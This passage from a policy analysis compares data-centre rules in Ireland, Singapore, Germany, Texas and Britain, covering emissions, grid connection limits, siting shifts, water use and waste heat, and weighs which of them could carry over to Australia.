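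Emissions from Ireland's power stations fell sharply in 2023, when the country burned less coal and imported more electricity, even as data centres used more power. Emissions would probably have fallen further without that growth, but past emissions don't show by how much. If gas plants had supplied all of the 3.65 TWh increase in data centres' electricity use since 2021, they would have emitted about 1.5 million tonnes in 2025. The actual figure depends on how much wind power and imported electricity would have been available anyway.

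### What happened to investment in Ireland

The first rule delayed some projects. In August 2024, for example, South Dublin County Council refused Google permission for another data centre, partly because the grid had too little spare capacity. But companies that already had connections kept expanding, so the limits gave existing operators an advantage over new ones. Rules that cover only new Australian connections could have the same effect.

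Some developers looked for ways to run data centres on gas without connecting to the electricity grid. The Irish government opposes these "islanded" sites, but the new connection policy can't regulate a site if its developer never applies for an electricity connection. The gas-powered site proposed near Darwin could raise the same problem in Australia.

Interest in building data centres in Ireland has continued despite the limits and the new conditions. An early survey by the grid companies found that data centres could add 5.8 GW of demand in the medium term, compared with their average demand of less than 0.9 GW in 2025. The survey measures interest rather than investment, so it probably includes many projects that will never go ahead.

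The new policy also does not cover a large amount of growth. EirGrid forecasts that data centres with existing contracts will raise their use from 9.4 TWh in 2025 to 14.6 TWh in 2034, or 31% of national demand. The forecast may be too high or may count more sites, because its starting figure is well above the 7.66 TWh that CSO metered. Still, the forecast increase of 5.2 TWh equals the annual use of nearly four example facilities, and these data centres would not have to bring the new supply that the 2025 policy requires.

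It is too early to know whether that policy will attract new wind farms or only new gas plants. The grid companies had until the end of March 2026 to publish the application process, and building a data centre takes at least 18 months. Any site that opens under the policy will then have six years to meet the renewables duty, so the closest foreign match to Australia's plan will have few results before the Australian bill reaches Parliament.

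### Whether any of these rules changed what data centres do

The clearest evidence is that limits on data centres can affect where they are built. After Singapore stopped approving new sites, operators built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor, which had very few large data centres in 2021 and now has one of the biggest clusters in Southeast Asia. Cheaper land and power also attracted them, and demand was growing throughout the region. But companies that wanted to serve Singapore had little choice but to build nearby, so the limit almost certainly contributed to Johor's growth.

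Singapore's rules reduced the strain on its grid, but some of the electricity use moved to Malaysia, where coal supplies much of the power. A national minimum standard in Australia would prevent similar shifts between states, but not shifts overseas.

Evidence that rules reduce electricity use is weaker. Ireland's slower growth after 2022 is the best sign among these countries. Germany's efficiency limit for new sites took effect only in July 2026, and those sites have two years to meet it. Operators also have their own reasons to save electricity, so a lower average PUE would not prove that the act had worked.

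The connection rules in Texas and Britain are mainly meant to shorten the queue for grid connections. A shorter queue makes network planning easier, but it does not reduce electricity use if the projects that leave it would never have been built.

None of these places offers good evidence that a rule has cut data centres' water use. The policies compared here for Ireland, Texas and Britain include no water requirements, New York is still studying water use, and the EU only requires reporting. On water, Australia can learn more from the numerical limits in New South Wales than from most of the countries in the table.

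### Lessons that don't carry over easily

Ireland's whole electricity system is less than a fifth the size of Australia's National Electricity Market, and most of its data centres are in one city, so a few large sites can threaten the national supply. In Australia the main risk is local, in western Sydney and parts of Melbourne. A strict rule about nearby generation might make sense in those areas but waste money where the network has spare capacity.

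The weather also affects which backup is best. Ireland gets little solar power in winter, when its demand is highest, and wind can be weak for several days, so a four-hour battery is not much help. Australia has large midday solar surpluses that a battery can store for the evening nearly every day. Copying the Irish capacity duty could lead developers to build gas plants where batteries would supply most of the backup needed.

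Data centres are easier to cool in Dublin, London and Frankfurt than in Sydney because the outside air is cool enough for most of the year. This is probably one reason European governments have been slower to limit water use than electricity use. A very low PUE limit that works in Germany could push an Australian site towards cooling towers, which save electricity but use more water. Singapore is hot, but its humidity means its experience with evaporative cooling is not a close guide to inland Australia, where the air is drier.

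Germany's rule on waste heat would be even harder to copy. A new site there must reuse 10% of its energy, rising to 20% for sites that open from July 2028, with exemptions where no heat network can take the waste heat. Many German cities have these networks, which pipe hot water to homes. Sydney and Melbourne have few of them and need much less heating, so most Australian sites would need an exemption.

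Singapore can ration capacity because land is scarce and companies will pay a lot to be close to its banks and undersea cables. Australia also has some customers who need fast local service, but it hopes to attract AI training too, which could be done almost anywhere. Making companies compete for a small national quota would probably drive away much more of that work than requiring them to buy new power would.

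Texas is more like Australia in some ways, with hot summers, a lot of wind and solar power and a wholesale market in which prices can rise sharply. That makes its rules for cutting demand worth copying once they have been tested in a few emergencies. But Texas's main grid lies entirely within the state, so its legislature could impose one set of rules without negotiating with its neighbours, whereas Australia's eastern grid crosses several states.
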